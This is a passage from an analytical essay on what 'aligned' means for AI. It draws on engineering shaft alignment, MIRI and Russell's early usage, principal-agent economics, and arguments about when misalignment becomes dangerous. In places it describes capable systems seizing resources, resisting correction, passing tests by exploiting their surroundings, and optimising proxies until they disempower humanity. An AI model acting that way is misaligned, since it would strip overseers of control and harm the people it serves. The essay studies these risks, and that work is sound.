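A spare shaft in a crate is neither aligned nor misaligned, because it has nothing to line up with. Once it is connected to a pump, it is one or the other, provided someone has set a tolerance. The Acoustical Society's *Part 1* gives tolerances for horizontal machines with a shaft on each side of the coupling, but it does not cover vertical ones. Its tolerances therefore don't determine whether a vertical pump is aligned, even if the pump is vibrating badly enough to damage itself. A fitter could still use another standard, and *Part 1* suggests that its principles may apply to vertical machines too.

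On the fit reading, the same goes for AI systems. Suppose a laboratory has trained a language model to continue passages of text but hasn't yet decided what to use it for. No one can say whether the model is aligned until someone supplies a target and a measure. It may be closely aligned with the target "continues a passage as its author would" but badly misaligned with "gives safe medical advice".

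A target may also not cover everything a system is asked to do. Suppose a library writes rules for its chatbot that cover only loans, fines and opening hours, and a child asks the chatbot for a poem about a heron. An answer about a fine would either follow the rules or break them, but the poem does neither. The librarians may dislike the poem and write a new rule, but that would be a new target.

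On the loyalty reading, the neutral cases are systems without attitudes, like the stone in the first section. If the video recommender has no aims, it is neutral too, even when many viewers regret the time they spent watching.

A shaft still in its crate is neutral, meaning neither aligned nor misaligned, rather than somewhere between the two. A fitter can correct a slightly misaligned shaft, one just outside tolerance, by putting a thin shim under the motor's feet, but a shim can't align a shaft that hasn't been installed.

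Suppose a company announces that its new model is "aligned", and neither its statement nor the context suggests a target. On the fit reading, the company has said nothing that evidence could refute. On the loyalty reading, the announcement is premature until the company can show that the model has aims at all, which philosophers may dispute for decades. The problem with the fit reading is easier to fix, because the company could publish a target tomorrow. This makes the fit reading convenient for auditors, but it doesn't show that people have that meaning in mind when they use the word.

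### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, used the term "Friendly AI" before they adopted "alignment". "Friendly", like "loyal", applies only to agents. A reader quoted in Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* remembers that "Friendly AI" confused people because its intended meaning was fairly different from its plain meaning.

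In December 2014, MIRI released a research agenda that used the new word (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) applied "aligned" to "a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals". It set out three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

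A defender of the loyalty reading can cite this definition, because only something with goals can pursue them. The agent in the third challenge also sounds more like a cooperative employee than a well-adjusted machine. But Soares and Fallenstein traced the danger to incentives, not ill will. In their view, almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a very capable system would have an incentive to take resources that people are using and to resist attempts to change it. They saw no reason to expect artificial agents to have a human lust for power or human compassion. They also called an architecture that would reliably pursue whatever goals people gave it "alignable in the first place", much as a fitter might describe a motor whose feet could take shims.

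The agenda also addressed the range of conditions discussed earlier in this section. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which a genetic algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The device passed the test, but it would presumably have produced nothing in a room without computers. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that extensive testing is not enough for a system that might cause a catastrophe, and that its builders also need to understand why it should behave well in situations they never imagined.

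Around the same time, Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, called for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, quoted the passage, in which he added that the field would have to solve this "value alignment problem" even for relatively unintelligent systems. The phrase needed explaining at first, and Quanta Magazine asked him what it meant in the interview *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).

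Russell often applied "aligned" to an objective that people write down for a machine. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, he warned that a system's utility function, a ranking of possible outcomes that he presumed a human designer would specify, might not be "perfectly aligned" with human values. Writing for BBVA OpenMind, he called the spontaneously evil machines of fiction vanishingly unlikely and thought the more likely problem was that people would give machines objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own". "Perfectly" and "imperfectly" suggest a match that comes in degrees, and a written formula can match or fail to match human values without being on anyone's side. Once a machine pursues the objective, though, the objective functions much like the machine's own aim, so Russell's usage also gives some support to the loyalty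 reading.

Human values are much harder to determine than the line of a pump's shaft. Russell's lecture slides on value alignment list the obvious difficulties. People are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and their values differ between individuals and cultures. He found some hope in the vast amount of evidence about how people behave and how others feel about that behavior.

In *AI alignment*, an entry he originally wrote for the website Arbital, Yudkowsky says the term is meant to convey pointing an AI in a particular direction, as people still have to point a rocket once they have built it. He was wary of "control problem" because it can sound adversarial, as though the rocket were already heading the wrong way and people had to wrestle with it. He also thought "AI safety" misleading because it suggested that safety was separate from building the system well. He pointed out that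 engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that don't fall down.

Yudkowsky's rocket image suits the fit reading, because a rocket has a heading but cannot take sides. But he defines AI alignment more broadly, as the research topic of how to develop sufficiently advanced AI so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world". A rocket pointed in exactly the right direction can still explode on the launch pad, so an aligned heading does not guarantee a good outcome. Researchers now sometimes use *outcome alignment* to mean that a system produces the results its principal wants, by whatever route, and to distinguish this from intent alignment. Yudkowsky kept Russell's phrase "value alignment problem" for the narrower task of matching an AI's preferences to human ones.

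Jha and colleagues date the noun phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, when Yudkowsky, Christiano and others were using it. Other academics and companies adopted it over the next few years, and it took on more meanings.

Some of the people involved disagree about why the word caught on and what it was meant to cover. One of them recalled in 2024 that MIRI had coordinated with Russell to introduce "AI alignment", largely because MIRI wanted a more neutral-sounding term than "Friendly AI". "Friendliness" had suggested that the problem was only to give a system good values, when MIRI meant the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to aim. On this account, Russell and later Christiano had a narrower idea of alignment, centred on a system's goals or intentions, and MIRI failed to agree on a common meaning with Russell.

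Christiano remembers it differently. He thinks he first saw "aligned" in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, where it already had a narrow definition in terms of goals. He says someone suggested "alignment" to him by email as a replacement for "AI control", to refer to the problem between developers and the AI they build. He also says virtually every problem people discussed under the new name was a problem of intent alignment. He finds the broad definition useless as well, because it would let many people who work on AI, including those who simply make it more capable, say they work on alignment, since they believe they are helping AI produce good outcomes.

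The documents partly support both accounts. Soares and Fallenstein did define "aligned" by goals, so Christiano is right that the narrow sense was there early and came from MIRI. The Arbital entry uses the word for a whole field and objects that a rival term sounds adversarial, so the wish for a neutral word probably wasn't invented in hindsight. MIRI's researchers seem to have used the word in both ways without settling on either. Neither recollection mentions anyone choosing "aligned" because it suggested taking sides, but what people remember years later about a choice of words is weak evidence.

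### Blocs, dungeons and late dinner guests

A defender of the loyalty reading can object that this account gives too much weight to the word's use for machinery. "Aligned" had other uses in English before AI researchers adopted it, and some of them apply only to agents, as when governments align themselves with blocs. During the Cold War, countries such as India and Yugoslavia had political attitudes but called themselves non-aligned because they had joined neither side.

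Games also use the word in an agent sense. In the first version of Dungeons & Dragons, published in 1974, players chose whether a character was lawful, neutral or chaotic. In a 1976 article, Gary Gygax added a second scale from good to evil, which gives nine combinations. In *Alignment*, a 2025 Language Log post, the linguist Mark Liberman suspects that the game helped to spread the word through the wider culture. One of his readers traces this use to Chainmail, an earlier game of large battles between Law and Chaos, in which a creature's alignment was the force it would fight for, which is very nearly the loyalty reading. If "aligned" means being on a side when it describes countries and game characters, perhaps it means the same when it describes an AI system that has aims.

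These uses show that the fit reading isn't the only natural one, but they differ from one another. In Dungeons & Dragons, a tyrant may be lawful evil, and Robin Hood is chaotic good. These labels describe a character's moral outlook and leave open whom he serves, so two lawful evil tyrants can be at war with each other. If the reader is right, the game's word first named a side and later came to describe a moral outlook. Only the earlier use supports the loyalty reading.

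Sociologists apply the word to people without meaning loyalty. A 1976 paper by Randall Stokes and John Hewitt, which Liberman quotes in his second post, describes "aligning actions", such as apologies and excuses. These help people fit their conduct to one another's and repair what Stokes and Hewitt call misalignment between what someone does and what the culture expects. A guest who turns up an hour late for dinner and explains that her train broke down is bringing her conduct back into line with her hosts' expectations, whether she is devoted to them or barely knows them. Liberman thinks this is exactly what people now mean by alignment in AI. That seems a little too strong, since many AI researchers have a system's goals in mind, while Stokes and Hewitt were writing mainly about conduct. But their paper shows that "aligned" can describe a fit even between things that belong to agents,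 such as their conduct.

The opposites of "aligned" also suggest that the AI usage is closer to the engineering sense than to the sense of taking sides. A country that joins the other bloc is hostile or opposed, and one that joins neither is non-aligned, but people rarely call either of them "misaligned". An evil wizard in Dungeons & Dragons isn't misaligned either, since evil is one of the game's alignments. Fitters, sociologists and AI researchers all use "misaligned" for something that departs from where it ought to be. This is modest evidence, because speakers can add "mis-" to a word and gradually change what the result suggests.

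Everyday usage seems to be mixed. One of Liberman's readers, who works in technology, took a concern to her manager and was comforted when he told her he was "totally aligned" with her. She presumably took him to mean that he agreed with her and would support her. Another reader, who had never played Dungeons & Dragons, associated alignment with paying extra for new tyres.

It would be hard to work out which of these uses AI researchers drew on. Liberman counted scholarly search hits for "alignment" and compared them with hits for the common word "results" to allow for the growth in publishing. In the early 1970s, "results" had more than ten times as many hits as "alignment". By 2010–14 "alignment" had overtaken it, but by 2020–24 "alignment" had only about half as many hits as "results". These rough counts suggest that AI researchers picked up a word that was already fashionable in many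 fields, including some where it had nothing to do with aligning shafts or taking sides.

Calling an AI system "aligned" because its behaviour fits a specification is ordinary English. Engineers use the word for a measurable match between things that have no attitudes, sociologists use it for conduct that meets expectations, and Yudkowsky explained the AI term by comparison with pointing a rocket. Using "aligned" to mean that the system is on our side is also ordinary English, since countries align with blocs and Soares and Fallenstein defined the AI term by the goals a system pursues.

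The word's history can't show which concept is better. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that can't be cut, and physicists kept the name after they learned to split atoms. Insisting on the original meaning would have gained them nothing. Similarly, neither the use of "aligned" in machine shops nor its use for the armies of Law and Chaos is a reason to keep a reading that misleads people. The fit reading may leave them unprepared for a system that works against them, and the loyalty reading may lead them to look for treachery when they should be checking a specification.

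## Aligned incentives: fit without loyalty

Economists also talk about alignment, and their usage is a good test of the two readings because they study people with aims. An economist who says that a bonus aligns a manager's incentives with the shareholders' interests means that the manager will benefit from serving the shareholders well, whether or not he cares about them.

### Principals and hired parties

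An orchard owner hires a picker and lets her decide how fast to work and how carefully to treat the branches. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) define an agency relationship as a contract of this kind, in which a principal engages someone to perform a service and delegates some decisions to them. Economists call the person hired the "agent", but "hired party" avoids confusion with the philosophical sense of the word.

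If both people pursue their own interests, the picker probably won't always do what is best for the owner. The owner can reduce the problem by choosing how to pay her or by paying for supervision. The picker can also offer a guarantee, such as a deposit she forfeits if she breaks branches. Some loss usually remains, which Jensen and Meckling call the residual loss. They add it to the costs of supervision and guarantees to get the total "agency costs".

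The picker hasn't betrayed anyone in this account. Jensen and Meckling open their paper with a passage from Adam Smith, who didn't expect company directors to watch over other people's money as anxiously as partners watch over their own. They describe the general problem as getting the hired party to behave "as if he were maximizing the 'principal's' welfare". A picker with a suitable bonus would protect the branches for the money, and the owner would get the same harvest as from a loyal picker who protected them for the owner's sake.

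Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) note in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that if the principal and the hired party share the same objective, the principal can get the best possible result without incentive pay. A completely loyal hired party would therefore need no bonus, so economists have most reason to talk about aligning incentives when the principal can't assume loyalty.

### Paying by the crate

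Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by how much they distort the hired party's efforts and how much risk they add to her pay. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, presents a version of the model without risk, in which both parties care only about their average gains.

Suppose the picker puts effort *a*₁ into picking and *a*₂ into taking care of the branches. Write the two efforts together as *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂). Their value to the owner is

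*f*·*a* = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂,

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the values of one unit of each effort. The owner can't base pay on this total, because much of the benefit of careful work appears only in later harvests and no court could check it. She uses a proxy instead, a measurable stand-in such as the number of crates filled. The measure is *g*·*a*, where *g*₁ and *g*₂ show how much it rises with each effort. The picker receives a salary *s* plus a bonus at rate *b*, so her pay is *s* + *b*(*g*·*a*). Her efforts cost her ½|*a*|², or ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²), which means that each extra unit is more tiring than the last.

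An extra unit of picking earns her *bg*₁ and costs her *a*₁ in effort, so she picks more until the two are equal. She treats the branches in the same way, and the result is

*a* = *bg*.

The salary affects whether she takes the job but not how she works once she has taken it.

Next, the owner has to choose the bonus rate. Pay only moves money from one party to the other, so the total surplus is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort. With *a* = *bg*, this is

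*b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²|*g*|².

It is largest when *b* = (*f*·*g*)/|*g*|². Since *f*·*g* equals |*f*||*g*|cos θ, where θ is the angle between *f* and *g*, the best bonus rate is

*b* = (|*f*|/|*g*|) cos θ.

At any other rate, both parties could gain by switching to this one and adjusting the salary to share the improvement.

At the best bonus rate, the surplus is ½|*f*|²cos²θ. If the owner could specify the efforts directly, the ideal choice would be *a* = *f*, with a surplus of ½|*f*|². The bonus therefore achieves a fraction cos²θ of the ideal surplus. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) uses cos²θ as an index of how well a measure fits the principal's objective.

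Suppose picking and care are equally valuable to the owner, so that *f* = (1, 1). Ideally, the picker would put one unit into each. The work would be worth 2 and cost 1 in effort, leaving a surplus of 1. If the owner pays only by the crate, *g* = (1, 0) and the best bonus rate is 1. The picker then fills as many crates as she should but takes no care of the branches. Her work is worth 1 and costs ½, so the surplus is ½, half of the ideal. The angle between *f* and *g* is 45 degrees.

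The owner could also deduct bruised fruit from the count, since careless pickers bruise more of it. If this makes *g* = (1, 0.5), the best bonus rate is 1.2 and the picker chooses efforts of 1.2 and 0.6. Her work is worth 1.8 and costs 0.9, so the surplus is nine tenths of the ideal. She still picks a little too much and takes too little care, but the angle has fallen to about 18 degrees.

None of these formulas includes the picker's attitude to the owner. A picker who admires him and one who despises him will do the same work if they want money and dislike effort equally, and want nothing else from the job. Misaligned incentives don't imply ill will towards an employer or its customers either. Gibbons recounts how Sears once paid its car mechanics according to the profits on the repairs customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need.

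### What the angle measures

Gibbons separates the scale of a measure from its alignment. Suppose a crate holds a hundred apples and the owner starts counting apples instead of crates. The measure rises a hundred times as fast, so she should pay a hundredth as much per apple as she did per crate, and the picker will work as before. The lengths of *f* and *g* affect the bonus rate, but only the angle between them affects the share of the ideal surplus. Aligning two shafts is more complicated because they can have an offset as well as an angle.

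A measure can rise and fall with the principal's value and still be badly aligned with it. Gibbons repeats Baker's point that a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price may move together because both depend on the business cycle. But the share price also reflects work that will pay off years later, and this year's earnings don't, so a bonus based on earnings gives a manager no reason to do that work. Similarly, the number of crates picked and the value of the orchard's harvest may move together for decades because both depend on the weather, but paying by the crate still gives a picker no reason to be careful.

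The worst measure in this model is one at right angles to what the principal values, because no bonus based on it is worth paying. A measure that points in exactly the opposite direction is still usable. If the owner counts unpicked fruit and broken branches, so that *g* = (−1, −1), she can pay the picker to keep the count low and achieve the whole ideal surplus. The squared cosine is 1, although the measure runs against her interests. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) also uses the angle to measure alignment, but calls a measure perfectly aligned only when *g* is a positive multiple of *f*. The squared cosine shows the owner how useful the measure is, but under this definition she also needs the sign of the cosine to know whether the measure is aligned with what she values.

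The simple formula also assumes that the two tasks are equally hard and don't affect each other. Budde considers a principal who values only the first of two tasks and a measure that counts both equally. The simple formula gives a share of one half. But if doing either task makes the other easier, the share is three quarters, because some of the second task is then worth doing to make the first easier. Budde concludes that the fit between the measure and the principal's objective matters only to the extent that it brings the hired party's actions closer to the best ones.

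Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, finds that the best measure gives extra weight to the tasks the hired party finds easy. So a principal who insists on the best-aligned measure may not get the best results. Someone who says "incentives are aligned" could mean the pay scheme or the work it produces.

Holmstrom and Milgrom study what happens when workers must divide their attention among tasks. Their example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and pupils' speaking and writing, because the tests covered only narrow basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed salary can be best even when some of the work can be measured well and people respond strongly to incentives. They think this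 may help explain why a freelance writer might be paid by the word while a staff reporter on the same publication receives a salary.

### Pickers who love trees

A defender of the loyalty reading can object that the model omits the picker's attitude to the owner only because economists chose to omit it. To add it, suppose the picker cares about the owner's gains half as much as her own. Under the crate bonus, she then takes some care of the branches without being paid for it. The best bonus rate falls from 1 to ½, her efforts are 1 on picking and ½ on the branches, and the surplus rises from one half of the ideal to seven eighths. If she cared about the owner's gains as much as her own, she would do the ideal work with no bonus at all.

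Loyalty clearly helps. But suppose another picker cares nothing for the owner and loves trees, and a unit of care gives her as much satisfaction as it gives the owner value. With the crude crate bonus at a rate of 1, she puts one unit into picking for the money and one into care because she loves the trees. Not counting her own satisfaction, the surplus equals the ideal. Her conduct fits the owner's interests better than the half-loyal picker's does, even though she has no loyalty to the owner.

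In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau (2026) shows that a firm does best to hire managers whose preferences are biased towards the parts of the job that it can't measure well. It can then pay strong bonuses for the parts it can measure and rely on the managers' preferences to keep them from neglecting the rest. This could explain why companies committed to environmental and social goals often tie little pay to those goals but hire chief executives who care about them.

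The title *Misaligned Agents* applies "misaligned" to people rather than pay schemes. Their preferences don't match the firm's, yet hiring them is the firm's best choice. If "aligned" meant loyal, it would be odd to say that a firm should look for misaligned managers, since that would seem to mean managers who weren't on its side. The statement makes sense if "aligned" describes fit, because a manager's preferences can be misaligned with the firm's while her actions, given her pay, fit its interests closely.

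Still, economists more often apply "aligned" to incentives or interests than to a person. We might agree that the crate bonus, with deductions for bruised fruit, aligns the picker's incentives with the owner's interests, but hesitate to say that the picker herself is aligned with the owner. Someone who reads "aligned" as loyalty can take this as a sign that the word means more when it describes a person. Similarly, in AI, a reward function (the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training) may be aligned with what its designers want even if the system they train with it is not.

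### Gaps in contracts and rewards

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) attribute the alignment problem to differences between the reward function designers specify and what the people concerned value. They see a clear analogue in the problem of principals and hired parties, whose contracts may not specify the intended behaviour in every situation.

Ideally, the parties would write what economists call a complete contingent contract, which states what to do in every possible case. The orchard owner could never finish writing one. She might remember to include rain and broken ladders, but not a neighbour's child asleep under a tree or a swarm of bees in the last row. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that human contracts are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete. People manage because law, social norms and other structures outside the contract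 fill many of the gaps. The picker knows that she must not lower a ladder onto a sleeping child, although her contract mentions only crates.

A fruit-picking robot trained to fill crates may not know to check for children before lowering its ladder. If its designers left children out of the reward function, it loses no reward by lowering the ladder onto a child. Adding children to the reward function would fix this case but not others the designers overlooked. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on building AI that can connect an incomplete contract with the social norms and laws around it, as people do.

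Kolt raises similar questions about a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website in a few months. The user doesn't say whether the agent may use any website it likes or how often it should ask for permission. A human assistant would see that some ways of making the money were out of bounds, even if nobody had listed them.

Loyalty often fills these gaps, because a loyal assistant asks herself what her principal would want, but it doesn't seem necessary. The picker moves the ladder because she doesn't want to hurt a child or go to prison, and she would do the same for an owner she disliked. If the owner cared more about his apples than the child's safety, it would be better for her not to be too loyal to him. The gaps show that a target based only on the written contract is too narrow. On the fit reading, the owner can include the relevant laws and norms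 in the target, although it may be hard to say exactly what they require.

A developer could use the economists' angle to measure value alignment. In that case, *f* would be the weights that users give to several qualities of a chatbot's answers, and *g* the weights that the chatbot's reward function gives to the same qualities. A smaller angle between *f* and *g* would mean that the reward function fits the users' values better.

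However, the angle depends on the units. Suppose the developer scores answers out of ten for accuracy and out of ten for politeness, and users value a point of each equally. Then *f* = (1, 1). Her reward function counts only accuracy, so *g* = (1, 0) and the squared cosine is one half. If she instead scores politeness out of a hundred, each point of politeness is worth a tenth as much and *f* becomes (1, 0.1). The squared cosine rises to 99%, although the reward function, the chatbot and the users' values have not changed.

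The orchard owner doesn't have this problem, because the effort required of the picker fixes the scale. If the owner measured care in smaller units, each unit would be less valuable but also less tiring. Once she allowed for this, as Budde's more general formula does, the crate bonus would still achieve half the ideal surplus. The developer needs an equally good reason to prefer one scale for politeness over another, and users' values alone may not provide one. She also has to decide which qualities to include and whose weights to use. The angle makes the comparison precise only after she has settled these questions.

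### Offering a bonus to a shaft

An incentive works only on something that responds to it. In the model of the picker, for example, she increases her effort until another unit is no longer worth the trouble. "Aligned incentives" therefore presupposes at least a minimal kind of agency, unlike "aligned shafts", since a fitter can't adjust a motor's position by offering it a reward.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use a definition of agency that suits this minimal role. They call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. A rock will rarely qualify, but a walking robot often will, although someone melting the robot down for scrap may find it more useful to think of it as metal. They set no threshold at which a machine becomes an agent. By this standard, many AI systems are agents, whether or not they have feelings or any attitude towards the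 people they work for.

A very simple program can respond to an incentive. It could start with no effort on either task and repeatedly move each effort halfway towards the corresponding component of *bg*. With *g* = (1, 0.5) and a bonus rate of 1.2, its efforts would go from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.3), then to (0.9, 0.45), and so on towards (1.2, 0.6), the efforts the picker chose. If the bonus rate changed, the program's efforts would change too, which is all the response that the mathematics requires. But the program doesn't want money or know that there is an orchard, so it would be a stretch to say that it had taken anyone's side.

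Korinek and Balwit point out that economists usually take the hired party's goals as given and look for incentives that will make that party act in the principal's interest, while AI developers try to give a system the right goals in the first place. They think the two problems are more alike than they seem, because principals use incentives when they can't simply reprogram the people they hire. Principals can sometimes change people's goals a little, as parents do when they teach children to be honest and military leaders do when they inspire their troops.

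This puts AI somewhere between the picker and the shaft. When developers train a model with rewards, they change the model itself, much as a fitter adjusts a motor by putting shims under its feet. The model doesn't have to know about the reward or want it for training to change its behavior. Once the model is in use, people may also try to influence it with promises, penalties or scores. Those are incentives in the economist's sense, and they work only if the model takes them into account. Kolt doubts that incentive design will be effective for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and on a huge scale.

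The economic sense of "aligned" therefore can't simply be carried over to every AI system. It applies best to systems that change their behavior according to what they stand to gain or lose. But it does show that "aligned" need not mean "on our side" whenever its subject has aims. The picker has aims, and her incentives can be aligned with the owner's interests even if she doesn't care about the owner at all.

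### A better offer

The loyalty reader's best reply is that a fit produced by incentives can fail when the payoffs change. Suppose a rival grower secretly offers the picker 1 for every unit by which she reduces her care of the branches, while the owner's bonus scheme stays the same, with deductions for bruised fruit and a rate of 1.2. A loyal picker would turn the offer down, but this picker accepts it. She still puts 1.2 into picking, but her care falls from 0.6 to −0.4, which means that she is now breaking branches. Her work is worth 0.8 to the owner instead of 1.8.

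Payoffs can also come from more ordinary sources outside the contract. Kaarbøe and Olsen note that teachers may teach to the test even when their school pays no bonus for good scores. The school may take good scores as a sign of talent and raise a teacher's salary later. Anyone who examined only her current contract would miss this incentive.

The owner can make the alignment more durable without relying on loyalty. If the picker has left a £200 deposit and is certain to lose it if she damages the trees, a £150 bribe isn't worth taking, though a £300 bribe may be. Repeated dealings can have a similar effect. Gibbons describes "relational contracts", informal agreements that no court enforces and that last because each party's reputation is too valuable to lose. A picker who hopes to return every summer has a good reason to refuse a small bribe this year, but that reason weakens as she approaches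 retirement. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015) note in *Formal Measures in Informal Management* that if the parties are too impatient, the ideal informal bonus isn't feasible, because keeping the promise isn't worth enough to them.

So aligned incentives can lapse, and the loyalty reader is right that loyalty is supposed to survive a better offer. On the fit reading, though, we judge the alignment of both contracts and shafts over a stated range of conditions. If two shafts are aligned at 1,800 revolutions per minute but not at 7,200, nobody should run them at 7,200, but they are still aligned at 1,800. Similarly, the deposit aligns the picker's incentives with the owner's interests for bribes up to about £200. If the owner fears larger bribes, she should include them in the range, and the deposit will then be too small.

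On this view, a loyal picker's conduct fits the owner's interests over a wider range of conditions, including tempting offers, but the range still has limits. Someone who would refuse £10,000 for herself may accept it to pay for her daughter's operation, and we wouldn't necessarily conclude that she had never been loyal.

The loyalty reader can answer that nobody can list every temptation in advance, just as nobody can write a complete contract, and that people value loyalty because it covers cases they haven't thought of. The owner can state a broad range, such as "whatever anyone offers the picker", without listing the cases, but this gives her no evidence that the picker's conduct will fit throughout it. For that, she needs to know what keeps the picker honest. If it is the deposit, she can work out roughly when it will fail. If it is affection for her, she may be more confident about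 offers she can't foresee, provided she has judged the picker's character correctly.

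## Whether misalignment stays dangerous if every misfit counts

The orchard's owner loses some fruit and a few branches to the misfits there. People who warn about misaligned AI have something much worse in mind, and the fit reading seems to make their warning trivial. If any misfit makes a system misaligned, then a system that is slightly too enthusiastic about green tea is misaligned, and calling a system misaligned gives nobody much reason to worry.

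Thorstad makes a similar complaint about what he calls the argument from misalignment. Its first premise is that people will soon build and deploy many misaligned systems. Its second is that misaligned systems would probably pursue things such as power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. The argument works only if "misaligned" means the same in both premises. If the green-tea system counts as misaligned, the first premise is almost certainly true, but the second is hard to believe, because most agents that value something slightly too much don't try to take over the world for it. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

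He suggests two stronger senses of "misaligned" that might support the second premise. In "catastrophic underweighting", a system treats some kinds of human disempowerment as far less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of disempowering people.

The fit reading can express both of Thorstad's stronger senses. For catastrophic underweighting, the feature is how bad the system considers human disempowerment, the target is how bad it ought to consider it, and the tolerance rules out a large shortfall. The stronger senses are therefore particular kinds of misfit, and someone who means one of them has to say so. Similarly, we say that a person who owes a friend £3 for a coffee and a family about to lose its house are both in debt, and we ask how much they owe to tell the cases apart.

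Rapid swamping also depends on what a system can do. Suppose a system counts human disempowerment as −1 billion and each extra cup of green tea as +1, however many cups people have already drunk. It has no reason to seize control if that would let it add only a million cups, but with the same values it does have a reason if it could add a trillion. The system would be much safer if the total value it placed on tea levelled off well below a billion, because no quantity of tea could then outweigh disempowerment.

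### Blaming misalignment afterwards

If every misfit counts as misalignment, the word might become an excuse for every failure. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that "misalignment" can become a catch-all explanation. Nobody can observe intentions directly, so after almost any disaster someone can say that the system did what people didn't intend. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. It would have been aligned by the knowledge and intentions of the time. But if Transformers later severely harmed society, a critic who judged by consequences could call the system misaligned in retrospect.

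Großmann's remedy is to fix the target in advance. He compares this with the law of negligence, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time. His remedy is compatible with the fit reading, since a claim of alignment already has to specify a target, a range of conditions and a tolerance. Suppose a hospital's rostering program follows every rule the hospital gave it, and a nurse crashes her car on the way to a shift. The outcome is terrible and nobody intended it, but the program was not misaligned with its rules. The greenhouse thermostat is misaligned all summer, but its error does no harm then because nobody needs the heater.

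He also objects that a standard based on consequences has no clear time limit. The hospital can supply one, for example by requiring that no nurse work more than 48 hours in any week. If the managers later find that 48 hours is too many, they can say that the program was aligned with a bad target. They should then change the rule and don't need to repair the program.

Specifying the target lets evidence refute the claim that a system is misaligned, but it doesn't make misalignment dangerous. For example, a work roster that misses its target because it gives one nurse 49 hours is also misaligned.

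### One degree off course

Danger depends on the misfit, the system's reach and its optimising power, meaning how far it can push the world towards whatever it is selecting for. Yudkowsky used a rocket to explain "alignment". If that rocket flies in a straight line, one degree off course, and nothing corrects it, it will be 1.7 metres off after 100 metres. By the distance of the Moon, the same one-degree error will have put it about 6,700 kilometres off, nearly twice the Moon's width.

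The rocket is still a mild example, because its miss grows only in proportion to the distance and nothing pulls it towards a bad destination. A system that selects among outcomes can behave differently. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, treat misfit and optimising power as separate quantities. In one of their examples, two trains are approaching a railway junction, and an AI agent controls a switch in front of each. People value letting both trains go straight on at 0.9, turning only the second at 0.7 and turning only the first at 0.4. If both trains turn, they crash, which people value at 0. The agent agrees about the first three outcomes but values the crash at 1.

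The agent therefore disagrees with people about one outcome in four, whatever its optimising power, *k*, but what it does depends on *k*. In one form of optimisation that Cross and colleagues describe, the probability of each outcome is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by *e* to the power of *k* times the agent's value for it. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the probability of a crash is 25% when *k* is 0, 31% when *k* is 1, 70% when *k* is 10 and over 99% when *k* is 50.

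Another agent is wrong only about turning the second train, which it values at 0.8 instead of 0.7. Like the agent that causes the crash, it disagrees with people about one outcome in four, but as its optimising power increases it settles on letting both trains go straight on, which is exactly what people want. It is comparable to the green-tea enthusiast. Counting disagreements can't distinguish the two railway agents, because the harm depends on which outcome an agent gets wrong.

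Cross and colleagues prove a general result about tests that limit the rate of disagreement. Suppose there are finitely many states of the world, and people value some more than others but regard none as perfect. Then any test that allows disagreement about even one state will let through some catastrophic value function, meaning one that drives human value to its minimum as optimising power increases without limit. If people regard several states as perfect, the test can usually be looser. But the result is only that some of the value functions that pass are catastrophic, and the agent that slightly overvalues a turn passes too.

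The danger also depends on which outcomes are within an agent's reach. If a mechanical lock prevents both switches from turning at once, the first agent can't cause the crash, no matter how much it values a crash or how good it is at getting what it values.

### Ten hours of lessons

The railway agent places a high value on a disaster, a mistake its makers may seem likely to notice. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that a system can also do great damage merely by ignoring something people care about.

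In the model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and her utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so she can't have as much as she likes of everything, and each attribute has a minimum value. She gives a robot a proxy for her utility that counts only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy until it reaches its maximum, or forever if it has no maximum.

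Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

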